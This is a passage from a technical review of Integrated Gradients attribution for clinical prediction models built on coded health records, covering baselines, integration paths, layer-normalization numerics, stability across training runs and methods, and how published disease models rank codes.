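The average embedding represents a typical code. Diabetes scores 0 in the table because it raises the risk exactly as much as the average code does. The three scores add up to 0, since this patient's risk equals the baseline's. The scores show which codes are riskier than average but not why the patient's risk is 27%.

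Expected gradients, a method that Gabriel Erion and colleagues published in 2021, uses real patients as baselines. It draws a sample of records from the training data, runs Integrated Gradients against each one and averages the scores. The scores then add up to the model's output for the patient minus its average output for the sample, so they explain how the patient differs from others. Codes that the patient lacks can also get a score. In the example, the missing check-up scores 0.033, which brings the total to 0.242.

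Expected gradients has its own problems with codes. If half of the sampled patients have high blood pressure, the patient's own code for it gets no credit in that half of the comparisons. Rare codes seldom appear in the sample. If one patient in 1,000 has a code, about 95% of samples of 50 patients will not include it, so its absence scores zero. In sequence models, the records may also be misaligned. The fifth token may be a cataract in one record and a blood test in another, and the path then runs from one to the other.

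The baseline in the last row differs from the record by a single code. By completeness, that code's score equals the whole change in output, which is also the effect of deleting the code.

### Zeros and rare codes

The 2017 argument for the all-zero embedding is that training gives unimportant words small embeddings. This argument is weak for rare codes because training has few chances to adjust their embeddings, whose lengths may therefore depend more on the software's starting values than on the disease. For example, if an embedding has 128 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, it starts with a length of about 11, and a code that occurs in five patients may keep roughly that length even if it is unimportant. If the standard deviation is 0.02 instead, the starting length is about 0.23, and a rare code looks unimportant even if it stands for an aggressive cancer.

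With a zero baseline, a code's score is the dot product of its embedding and the averaged gradient. A nearly random embedding with a large norm can therefore produce a large score of either sign. The score may still be faithful, since the network responds to those random numbers, but an epidemiologist who treats the code as a possible risk factor because of it would be misled by noise. Plotting the norm of each embedding against the number of patients with the code would show how far the 2017 argument applies to a given model.

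### The average embedding on health records

*Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories* (Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on baselines for coded records. It addresses two complaints about Integrated Gradients: that it lacks a principled baseline for sequences of codes, and that it tends to give almost every code some score, which makes the results hard to read.

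Their baseline is the average input embedding, which they calculated on the validation set, the data held out for tuning the model. They chose it to keep the points along the path close to typical sequences. They tested it on two tasks, predicting new heart failure in MIMIC-IV and early death in a second dataset, MDC. The average embedding improved both deletion measures, raising comprehensiveness and lowering sufficiency.

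This is good evidence that the baseline matters for clinical transformers, but it has two limitations. First, a deletion test favours a baseline that matches the value it substitutes for deleted codes, so the average-embedding baseline would benefit if the test substituted the average embedding, but not if it dropped the codes from the sequence. Second, the average embedding can itself be close to zero. If 10,000 codes had embeddings of length 1 pointing in unrelated directions, their average would have a length of only about 0.01. The average differs much from the zero vector only when the embeddings share a common direction or a few frequent codes dominate the average.

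The second part of the method, GS-IG, is meant to produce shorter lists of codes. It keeps the straight path but changes the spacing of the points, placing them at α = t^θ instead of α = t. With θ = 2, for example, the point halfway through the calculation lies only a quarter of the way along the path. For each patient, GS-IG uses the θ that minimises a group-sparsity measure, the ℓ₂,₁ norm, which is the sum of the lengths of the tokens' score vectors. For the three-code patient with a zero baseline, the lengths are 0.059, 0.132 and 0.059, which add up to 0.251 when summed before rounding. Amirahmadi and colleagues report that GS-IG lowered the measure by 9 to 18% and changed comprehensiveness and sufficiency negligibly.

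The reduction needs an explanation, because moving along the same path at a different speed cannot change the exact scores. If g(α) is the gradient at point α, substituting α = t^θ gives

∫₀¹ g(α) dα = ∫₀¹ g(t^θ) θt^(θ−1) dt

The factor θt^(θ−1) corrects for the uneven speed. If the software includes it, the scores for different values of θ can differ only in numerical error, and choosing θ by the sparsity measure means choosing the error that makes the scores look sparsest. The gain should then disappear as the number of steps grows.

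If the software leaves the factor out and averages the gradients at the new points, it calculates a different quantity. For the three-code patient with θ = 2, the average gradient falls from 0.0837 to 0.0585, because more of the points lie near the baseline, where the sigmoid is flat. The codes then score 0.059, 0.117 and 0, which add up to 0.176, 30% less than the true rise of 0.251. The group-sparsity measure also falls by 30%, although the ranking is the same and no code has dropped out.

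Either source could produce a reduction of 9 to 18%. A user can tell them apart by increasing the number of steps, because the completeness gap goes to zero only if the factor is present. Either way, a lower value of this measure does not prove that the explanation has become more concentrated, because uniformly smaller scores also lower it. The average baseline is the more important part of the work.

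### A similar patient without the disease

Sometimes the sign of a disease is that something is missing. On a chest X-ray, a collapsed lung can show as a dark area. A black baseline has the same value there as the image, so the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is close to zero and the area scores almost nothing. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, propose a stricter standard for medical baselines, which they call semantic missingness. It has three conditions:

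1. The model's output for the disease is close to zero at the baseline.
2. The baseline is a plausible medical input.
3. It is close to the patient's own input.

An input that meets all three is a counterfactual, a version of the same patient without the disease. Ideally, it differs from the patient only in the features that cause the prediction. Every other feature then scores exactly zero, because its value is the same at both ends of the path.

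Real counterfactuals are imperfect, so Geiger and colleagues also proved a bound on the error. If CF* is the ideal counterfactual and b is any other baseline, then

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; CF*)‖ ≤ C × ‖b − CF*‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector. The constant C depends on how large the gradient is, how fast it changes and how far the patient is from CF*. A baseline closer to the ideal therefore has a smaller upper bound on its error, though its error may still be larger than that of a more distant baseline. The proof also assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate, which fails at the kinks of a ReLU network.

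They tested the idea on pressure maps of swallowing, chest X-rays and brain scans, using two kinds of generative model to make the counterfactuals. One was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They adjusted the code until the classifier was 99% confident that the rebuilt image was healthy. The other was a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it while steering towards a healthy result. The table shows the share of the attribution that fell outside the area experts marked as diseased, so lower is better.

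| Baseline | Swallowing pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 50 random training samples | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 random healthy samples | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual (VAE) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual (diffusion) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Counterfactuals did best on all three datasets, but the gains were modest, and at least 60% of the attribution still fell outside the marked area. A blurred copy of the image nearly matched them on the chest X-rays, at 0.87. Random healthy people were hardly better as baselines than random people, so closeness to the patient seems to matter more than health. The researchers also planted a tumour-like shape in healthy brain scans, so the original scan was the exact counterfactual. The scores got steadily worse as the baseline moved from that scan towards all zeros.

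These results measure plausibility, since overlap with an expert's marking does not show that the network used the marked area. Geiger and colleagues also ran deletion tests but did not rely on them, because a map confined to the marked area did not consistently do well and the results depended on the replacement value. They suggest that the classifier may have used information outside the marked area. If so, a map that omits this information would look better to a physician but be less faithful to the model.

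The same problem can arise with diagnosis codes. Suppose a pancreatic cancer model relies on smoking, jaundice and weight loss, and the counterfactual is a smoker without jaundice or weight loss. Smoking then scores zero, however much it raises the predicted risk. That is correct for someone asking what separates this patient from other smokers, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know everything the model uses.

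The error bound also applies to multi-hot vectors, where the distance between two records is the square root of the number of codes on which they differ. If the ideal counterfactual removes 3 of a patient's 26 codes, the all-zero baseline differs from it by 23 codes, a distance of about 4.8. A counterfactual that wrongly removes a fourth code is at a distance of 1 from the ideal one, so its error bound is almost five times lower. Counterfactuals can also give a score to a code the patient lacks, such as a check-up code that appears only in the low-risk version of the patient.

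The method of making counterfactuals transfers less easily to records, because a generator for images can return any shade of grey, while one for records must either include a code or leave it out. There may also be several equally good counterfactuals for the same record. If the model predicts cancer only when jaundice and weight loss occur together, removing either code lowers the risk, and whichever code is removed gets all the credit. Averaging over several counterfactuals would split the credit between the two codes.

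*Counterfactual-Integrated Gradients* (Duell, Seisenberger and Fan, 2023) had already used counterfactual baselines for medical tables. Geiger and colleagues object that this work did not compare its baseline with others or measure the quality of the attributions. When they tested the method on images, it did slightly better than an all-zeros baseline on the pressure maps and X-rays but worse on the brain scans (0.72 against 0.65).

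A later method, *QUCE* (Duell, Seisenberger and colleagues, 2024), also changes the path. It starts from the patient's record and alters it in small steps until the model predicts the other outcome, and these steps form the path for the gradients. Each step balances three aims: a higher probability of the other outcome, a short distance from the patient, and a low reconstruction error from a VAE, which suggests that the altered record resembles the training data. Duell and colleagues designed QUCE for continuous features and illustrate it on a table of breast cancer measurements. On a multi-hot vector, the small steps would pass through records with 0.7 of a diagnosis, which the method was meant to avoid. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Medical Science* (Duell, 2024) applies this line of work to health records and adds Batch-Integrated Gradients, a variant for data recorded over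 time.

### Paths made for text

Integrated Gradients has the same problem with words as with diagnosis codes, because a point halfway between a word and the baseline is not a word. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers devised three new paths for language models.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path that passes close to real words. The algorithm searches a word's nearest neighbours for one roughly in the direction of the baseline. It adjusts that neighbour's embedding so that no entry moves away from the baseline, then repeats the search from there. With a padding baseline, the new path did better than the straight line in eight of nine combinations of language model and dataset. The intermediate points were closer to real words but still some way from them. For one model, the average distance to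 the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, was concerned instead that moving all the words at once can produce a sentence with another meaning. The sequential method moves one word at a time from the baseline to its real embedding and keeps the rest of the sentence intact. Enguehard also tried the mask token instead of padding as the baseline. The table averages the comprehensiveness results over the same nine combinations of model and dataset.

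| Path | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.194 | 0.386 |
| Discretized | 0.245 | 0.269 |
| Sequential | 0.393 | 0.413 |

Switching the baseline from padding to mask doubled the result for ordinary Integrated Gradients, a much larger gain than the discretized path achieved. With the mask baseline, the straight line beat the discretized path in all nine cases. The test does not seem to have become easier, because the gradient multiplied by the input, which needs no baseline, averaged 0.086 in one set of results and 0.085 in the other. The advantage Sanyal and Ren found for their path therefore depended largely on a poor baseline.

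The sequential method did best overall. Each baseline differs from the sentence by only one word, so by completeness that word's total score is the output for the full sentence minus the output with the word masked, which is the result of an ordinary masking test. The final normalisation divides all the scores by the same number, so it does not change the ranking. The method therefore ranks words by the effect of masking them, which explains why it does well in a test that removes words.

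For a patient with 26 codes, 27 runs of the model would rank the codes in the same order as the exact sequential method, while taking 50 steps for each code would require 1,300 gradient calculations. This difference matters because Enguehard needed about five days to score 2,000 film reviews on each of the two larger models. The sequential method also has the same weakness as deleting one code at a time, since both give redundant codes a score of zero.

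Sinha Roy and Kundu spaced the points evenly along the straight line and then moved each one to a nearby word. On one model and dataset, comprehensiveness was 0.389, compared with 0.248 for the straight line. But their method used a mask baseline, while their straight-line figures match those Sanyal and Ren obtained with a padding baseline. Enguehard's straight line with a mask baseline reached 0.445 on the same model and dataset, so the new path may have added nothing.

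Paths through real words also have large numerical errors, because the jumps between points are uneven. The median completeness gap was 30% to 110% for the discretized path and 15% to 31% for the evenly spaced version. Both ranges are far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues considered acceptable.

All three papers tested English text, mostly film reviews. The clinical studies by Lee and colleagues and by Amirahmadi and colleagues kept the straight-line path, as does PyHealth. A path through neighbouring codes would be hard to justify for rare diagnoses, because their embeddings may be close to random and their neighbours may then be medically unrelated. For time series, *TIMING* (2025) argues, much as Enguehard does, that raising all points from zero at once creates unfamiliar inputs and misses dependencies over time. It nevertheless found that ordinary Integrated Gradients performed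 remarkably well against recent alternatives.

### Layer normalization near a zero baseline

In many transformers, the straight path from zero runs into a numerical problem. Layer normalization, a standard component, rescales each token's vector x so that its entries have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1:

LN(x) = (x − mean) / √(variance + ε)

PyHealth's source code uses this formula, followed by learned weights. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Halving an embedding halves the numerator and almost exactly halves the denominator, so the rest of the network receives nearly the same vector as before. This fails only when the embedding is close to zero, where ε is no longer negligible.

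Take one code whose embedding has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let ε be 0.00001. A fraction α of the way from zero, the normalised vector has reached α/√(α² + ε) of its full strength. That is 30% after a thousandth of the path, 95% after a hundredth and 99% after a fiftieth. Nearly the whole change in the output happens before the first of 50 evenly spaced steps. If the output is proportional to this strength, the usual ways of placing the points give very different totals:

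| Rule with 50 steps | Total as a share of the true change |
|---|---|
| Right-hand sum, without the baseline | 3% |
| Plain average of 51 points, including the baseline | 623% |
| Gauss–Legendre | about 100% |

The right-hand sum misses the steep stretch. PyHealth uses the plain average, which gives the gradient at the baseline the same weight as the gradient at every other point. That baseline gradient is 316 times the true average. The Gauss–Legendre rule, Captum's default, places its points more densely near the ends of the path and works well here. With an ε of 10⁻¹², however, even its first point lies far beyond the steep stretch, so it misses almost the entire change. Checking the completeness gap would reveal all of these failures.

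Even exact scores can be odd, so adding steps does not solve everything. Suppose the model's output is 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of two codes after normalization, so that either code at full strength is enough to bring the output to 1. For a real patient with both codes, both strengths are practically 1, whatever the size of the embeddings. But along the path, the code with the larger embedding reaches full strength first and gets a higher score. Each code's score is proportional to the standard deviation of its embedding's entries. If one code's standard deviation is three times the other's, the codes score 0.75 and 0.25, although the model treats them identically in every real record.

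Layer normalization also undermines the original argument for a zero baseline. When it directly follows the embedding lookup, the length of an embedding has almost no effect on the output, so training has little tendency to shorten the embeddings of unimportant codes.

The problem arises only if the whole vector shrinks to zero before normalization. Lee and colleagues normalize before each transformer block, but their model adds an embedding for the order of visits, which they hold fixed along the path. The vector at the baseline is the visit embedding plus padding, which should be well away from zero. A baseline token with a sizeable embedding has the same effect. Developers who prefer a baseline of zeros can check the output at α = 0.01, which takes one extra run. If most of the change has happened by that point, the scores depend on a tiny part of the path.

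## Tests of stability across models, data and methods

Integrated Gradients can rank a patient's codes differently even when the baseline and path stay the same. Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same records produce two different networks, each with its own scores. The scores can also change with the type of model, the explanation method or a small difference in the record. Unstable scores matter more to an epidemiologist than to a developer looking for faults in one deployed network.

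### Measuring agreement

The table gives invented scores for one patient from two networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets all the random choices in training.

| Code | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Weight loss | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Long-term insulin use | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Cataract | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Researchers mainly use these measures to compare such lists:

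- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked codes that the two lists have in common. Here the top threes share jaundice and diabetes, so the overlap is 2/3. For longer records, k is often 10.
- Rank correlation is 1 if the order is identical, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here it is 0.7, mainly because weight loss drops from second place to fourth.
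- Sign agreement is the share of codes whose scores have the same sign. Here it is 4/5, because cataract changes sign.

The overlap between two rankings has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random rankings of 26 codes share an average of 3.8 codes in their top tens, so a 40% overlap for one patient is about what chance would produce. In a ranking of 1,000 codes for a whole cohort, the average falls to 0.1 codes, and a 40% overlap would be far above chance.

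Two sets of scores can be numerically close and still rank the features differently. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same models and compared the differences between runs with the differences between randomly generated explanations. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the numerical distance between two runs almost never exceeded the random baseline, but the change in the top three features exceeded it in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the sampling method. When many features have similar scores, a tiny change can reorder them.

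### Retraining the same network

Retraining a network can change the explanations for its predictions. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found, on film reviews and a diabetes dataset, that gradient-based scores could differ between networks trained with different seeds. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026), *Agree to Disagree* (2021) found that scores from Integrated Gradients and SHAP also varied significantly with the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The 2021 paper also checked the quality of the explanations, to separate real differences between networks from artefacts of the explanation method.

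The early evidence for health records concerns predictions. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained the same models on the same records to predict outpatient outcomes. Overall performance stayed stable, but results for individual patients could differ significantly. They did not test attributions, but completeness requires a patient's scores to add up to the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the baseline's. If one network predicts a 10% risk for a patient and another predicts 20%, and both predict 2% for the baseline, the scores must add up to 8 percentage points in the first network and 18 in the second.

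Apicella and colleagues tested which sources of randomness in training affect the features ranked as most important. In each pool of 100 networks, they varied only the initial weights, only the order of the training examples, only dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a network during training), or all three. They used three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms) and two image datasets. Within each pool, they took networks of nearly equal accuracy that gave the same answer for the same input, and compared their top features according to Integrated Gradients and three other methods.

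On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between top features more than changing the data order or the dropout did. On images, the effects of these three sources of randomness differed less. All four explanation methods showed the same broad pattern, which suggests that the networks themselves had changed. These changes were not visible in mean accuracy, which stayed between 95.4% and 95.9% on the handwritten digits whatever the source of randomness.

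None of these datasets contains diagnosis codes. Initial weights may matter more for codes, because a rare code's embedding can stay close to its random starting value, which changes with every seed.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports a more favourable result for ordinary Integrated Gradients on gene data. It scales each gene's rank to between 0 and 1 and measures the standard deviation across training seeds. The median standard deviation for Integrated Gradients was between 0.05 and 0.13 in every group of genes, compared with 0.278 for random rankings. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, varied more in every group.

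The rankings are therefore far from random, but a spread of 0.10 is about 100 places in a list of 1,000. A researcher could use such a list to separate the upper half from the lower half, but perhaps not to identify the top ten. The medians do not show whether the top genes move less than the typical gene.

### Correlated codes

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a paper from May 2026, proves that some of this instability is unavoidable when inputs are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* considers rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, for example by the average size of their scores, and defines three properties:

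- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's own scores do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense that scores add up to the change in the output.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first feature higher and another that scores the second higher. Under this assumption, no ranking has all three properties.

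To prove the theorem, suppose one training run gives the diabetes code a score of 0.7 and the code for long-term insulin use 0.1, and another run reverses the scores. A complete ranking must put one of the codes first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both networks. Either choice contradicts the scores of one network. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

The result is relevant only where its assumption holds. This is clearest when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change how well a model predicts and the training procedure favours neither. Each feature then ranks higher in half of the runs, so any fixed order is wrong for half of the models. Showing that interchangeable features lead to opposite rankings relies partly on an informal argument that exact ties almost never occur.

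Correlation alone does not make two features swap their order of importance between training runs. In a dataset of 569 breast tumours, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. The table shows how many of the dataset's 435 possible pairs swapped in more than 10% of comparisons. XGBoost builds many small decision trees in sequence.

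| Model | What changed between runs | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost with SHAP | Training seed and test cases | 162 (37%) |
| XGBoost with SHAP | Training seed only | 102 (23%) |
| Neural network with Kernel SHAP | Model | 380 (87%) |
| Neural network with Kernel SHAP | Only the sample that SHAP draws | 47 (11%) |

The first two rows show that changing the test cases inflates the figure. The standard setup in these experiments changed the test cases with every seed, so the 87% for neural networks is probably too high as well. The last row makes it unlikely that sampling noise in Kernel SHAP explains most of the swaps.

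None of these tests used Integrated Gradients, although the paper lists the method among the importance measures that the theorem covers. For neural networks, the theorem assumes that retraining produces opposite rankings. A researcher can check this by training the network several times, but the paper doesn't prove that it happens for every network. An argument based on very wide networks remains a conjecture.

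Codes for diabetes and its complications are likely to swap ranks between training runs. A model might use diabetic eye disease and diabetic nerve damage only as signs of long-standing diabetes, and retraining with a new random seed could then easily reverse their order. However, a complication that sharply raises the predicted risk should rank above the general diabetes code in nearly every run, even if the two always occur together. An epidemiologist who reads that eye disease ranks 8th and nerve damage 15th therefore needs to know how many networks the ranking came from.

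### Other types of model

Attribution scores can differ more between accurate models of different types than between two training runs of the same type. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP scores of pairs of models that gave the same predictions, with 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was below 0.5. Scores agreed much better between models of the same type than between models of different types, such as a tree-based and a linear model.

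The proposed explanation is that model types differ in how they can combine inputs. If jaundice and weight loss raise the risk mainly when they occur together, a tree-based model can learn the combination. A linear model must give each code a fixed effect and may assign some of the credit to other codes correlated with both. Thackshanaramana argues that more data will not close the gap when the true relationship contains such a combination.

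The size of the disagreement depends on a loose definition of "the same prediction", which required only that the models give the same yes-or-no answer, so predicted risks of 55% and 95% could count as agreement. The study used SHAP and LIME. Integrated Gradients could not have been used for the whole comparison, because the output of a decision tree changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

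In an Irish hospital study, *Explainable AI for Infection Prevention and Control*, Pham, Mai and colleagues (2025) applied Integrated Gradients to three types of neural network. They studied carbapenemase-producing Enterobacterales (CPE), gut bacteria that resist some of the strongest antibiotics. They trained two attention-based networks (TabTransformer and TabNet) and a ResNet, a network with shortcuts between its layers, to predict readmission, death and length of stay. They then took each feature's median rank across the three networks and five training folds, each of which held out a different part of the data. Codes related to CPE typically ranked below 650th out of about 1,000.

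Pooling makes the list less dependent on one network, but it can hide disagreement between networks. For example, a code that ranked 50th in all five folds of one network, 650th in all five of the second and 700th in all five of the third would have a median rank of 650. Pham and colleagues report wide ranges for some features that describe contact between patients, but they do not measure how well the three networks agree.

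They pooled the three networks in the same way to predict which patients carry CPE, but TabNet was barely better than guessing on this task. Its area under the curve was 0.558, compared with 0.773 for the ResNet and 0.781 for TabTransformer. Ranks from a network that has learned little add noise to the median, so it would be better to exclude such a network or give it less weight.

The low rank of the CPE codes may also come from averaging over all patients. Only 0.2% of the recorded hospital episodes were CPE-positive. If 0.2% of patients have a code, and it scores 0.5 for each of them and 0 for everyone else, its average score is 0.001. A code can be important for the few patients who have it and still rank low, even if all the networks give it the same scores.

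### Other explanation methods

Explanation methods can also give different results for the same trained model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across several types of model. Its interviews and its survey of 24 data scientists found no principled way of deciding which explanation to use. Some disagreement is expected because, for example, deletion and Integrated Gradients treat redundant codes differently.

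Hwang and colleagues showed that SHAP can give different explanations of the same prediction when it is rerun. SHAP fills in the features it leaves out, usually with values from a random sample of records. The researchers explained the same predictions five times, drawing a new sample of 100 records each time. For a transformer trained on the borrower data, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs. The top feature was much more stable on two small datasets, one on credit and one on diabetes, where it stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of runs. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than resampling did on the small datasets, and less on the large ones. If the same holds for coded records, retraining will be the larger source of instability for rare diseases, which offer few cases to learn from.

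Integrated Gradients gives the same scores on repeated runs of one network, apart from rounding, if the baseline and the number of steps are fixed and dropout is off. Expected gradients has the same sampling problem as SHAP because it uses a random sample of patients as baselines.

Repeatable scores are not necessarily good ones. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random sample with a few typical records chosen by a clustering algorithm. This made SHAP far more repeatable, but on the borrower data its top three features differed strongly from those computed with the full set of background records in 78% to 90% of comparisons. Integrated Gradients with a fixed but poor baseline could also produce repeatable but misleading scores.

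The clearest clinical comparison is in *A Reproducible Post-Valve-Replacement EHR Cohort for Comparative AI Studies* (Blattmann, Katalinic and colleagues, 2026). Its models predicted which of 3,890 heart-valve patients in MIMIC-IV would return to intensive care during the same hospital stay. They used only diagnoses from earlier admissions, since codes from the current one could have revealed the outcome. The table shows each category's share of total importance according to a simple correlation with the outcome, SHAP for an XGBoost model and Integrated Gradients for a transformer.

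| Category | Correlation | SHAP, XGBoost | Integrated Gradients, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past diagnoses | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Procedures | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Laboratory tests | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Drugs | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Vital signs and other monitoring | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Age, sex and similar | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both models rely most on laboratory tests, and this agreement is useful because their approaches are very different. The share for past diagnoses ranges from 1% to 27%. In the correlation column, each feature is measured separately, so a category with thousands of overlapping codes can add up to a large total. A model that already has a patient's latest blood results may gain little from an old diagnosis.

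The cause of the difference between 1% and 9% is unclear because the method, the model and the form of the data all differ. XGBoost received counts of each event, while the transformer received events in order. Blattmann and colleagues also trained a transformer on the counts, and applying both SHAP and Integrated Gradients to it would have shown how much of the difference comes from the method alone.

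### Small changes to the record

Early work on fragile explanations concerned changes to the input. According to Apicella and colleagues, Ghorbani and colleagues in 2019 called an interpretation fragile if someone could change an input so that it looked identical and got the same prediction but a substantially different explanation. In a photograph, this can mean changing every pixel by an amount too small to see.

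Any change to a list of codes is visible, because the smallest possible change adds, removes or replaces one code. Its importance depends on the code: one for a scratched eye is usually trivial, but one for a do-not-resuscitate order is not. A change can sensibly be called small if two competent coders could have produced the two versions from the same notes. For example, one coder might enter cancer of the pancreas with the site unspecified (C25.9) where the other enters cancer of the head of the pancreas (C25.0), or might leave out a chronic condition that did not affect the stay. A researcher can make such edits, keep those that barely change the predicted risk, and compare the scores of the codes that appear in both versions.

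Redundant codes would often fail this test. In the model where any one of three diabetes codes is enough, each scores 1/3 and jaundice, at 0.4, ranks first. If the coder leaves out one diabetes code, the other two score 1/2 each and jaundice falls to third place, although the prediction is the same. Both sets of scores are correct, and the diabetes codes add up to 1 in each. A reader who compares the two rankings would still think the basis for the prediction had changed.

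Someone can also alter the model on purpose. Consider a model with the output x₁, which depends only on the first of two codes, and a second model with the output

x₁ + 6x₁(1 − x₁)x₂

Because x₁ is 0 or 1 for every real patient, both models give the same predictions. But when the baseline is all zeros and the patient has both codes, the added term moves the whole score of 1 from the first code to the second. To hide a model's reliance on a code, a developer could in principle retrain a network to behave like this between the baseline and real records. A deletion test would reveal the reliance on the first code, since removing that code lowers the output to 0 and removing the second has no effect.

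### Averaging, grouping and ranges

Fixing the random seed is the simplest way to get the same list twice. This helps others reproduce a result, but the seed is arbitrary, and so is any part of the ranking that depends on it. More useful remedies use several trained networks. The table continues the example of the two runs that ranked diabetes and insulin use in opposite orders, and adds jaundice.

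| | Jaundice | Diabetes | Long-term insulin use | Both diabetes-related codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Second run | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Averaging produces a tie between the two codes, which is a fair description of what the runs have in common. It also puts jaundice first, although neither network did. For Integrated Gradients, the average has an exact meaning. By linearity, if F₁ to F_M are the outputs of M networks and all of them use the same baseline, then

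(1/M) × Σ IG(x; Fₘ) = IG(x; (1/M) × Σ Fₘ)

The averaged scores are therefore the scores of a model that averages the networks' outputs. If the hospital uses that combined model, the scores are as faithful as any from Integrated Gradients. If it uses only the first network, the averaged scores understate how much that network relies on the diabetes code.

*The Attribution Impossibility* estimates how many models an average needs. Let Δ be the average difference between two features' scores and σ the standard deviation of that difference across training runs. To keep the chance of a swap at or below 5%, the number of models must be at least

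M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

Three models are enough if the difference is as large as its standard deviation. For the two measurements of tumour size, the difference was only about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula gives about 120 models. In the experiment, averaging 10 models did not help this pair, and averages of 25 still swapped in 29.8% of comparisons. The rate was zero with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so they were presumably comparing the same average with itself. Features that are less evenly matched need fewer models before averaging helps. In one set of simulated data, averaging 25 models cut swaps between correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%.

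If two codes are interchangeable, Δ is zero and adding more networks will not establish which ranks higher. Adding up their scores is more informative than ranking them, and in the table the total is 0.8 in both runs. Codes should be grouped using medical knowledge or the ICD tree as well as the data. *The Attribution Impossibility* suggests grouping features whose correlation is above 0.5, but this rule can miss related codes when one is rare. For example, if 20% of patients have a diabetes code and 2% have both that code and one for diabetic eye disease, with no eye disease codes among the other patients, the correlation between the two codes is only 0.29.

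When scores are summed by group, positive and negative scores cancel out, so a total near zero can hide strong effects in opposite directions. Broad groups also do not remove disagreements between models and methods, as the figures for past diagnoses in the heart-valve patients show.

Averages and group totals need a measure of spread. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation across models, or how often each feature appears among the top ones. Hwang and colleagues also argue for reporting a distribution instead of a single run. For the diabetes code in the table, "0.1 to 0.7" is less misleading than "0.4", a score that neither network produced. With 25 networks, a researcher could report that jaundice was in the top ten in all 25 and diabetic eye disease in 11. This requires training the network 25 times, which is easy for a small model but may be impractical for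 a large transformer trained on millions of records.

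## Published disease models checked against medical knowledge

Researchers who publish a model of a particular disease mostly check Integrated Gradients by ranking the codes over many patients and seeing whether the top codes agree with what doctors already know. This is simpler than deletion or retraining. It tests plausibility, and the result depends partly on how they combine thousands of patients' scores into one ranking.

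### From patient scores to a population ranking

Suppose that in a sample of 5,000 patients, code A occurs in 1,000 and scores 0.01 in each, while code B occurs in 20 and scores 0.2 in each. Code A ranks higher by sum, 10 against 4, but code B ranks higher by average among the patients who have the code, 0.2 against 0.01. The sum measures how much a code adds to predictions across the whole population, and the average measures how much it adds for someone who has it. Averaging over all 5,000 patients, with zeros for those without the code, gives the same order as the sum.

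Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used the sum in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*. *A deep learning model to dynamically predict cancer-associated thromboembolism* (2026) also used the sum, and ranks diagnoses and laboratory tests by their contribution to predicted blood clots in cancer patients.

Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, adjusted the sum for frequency. Their models predicted which patients on hospital wards would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. They ranked medical terms that software had extracted from clinical notes, not billed codes. They multiplied each term's sum by log(N/n), where N is the number of hospital stays in the sample and n is the number in which the term appears. A term that appears in every stay therefore scores zero,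 because log(1) is zero.

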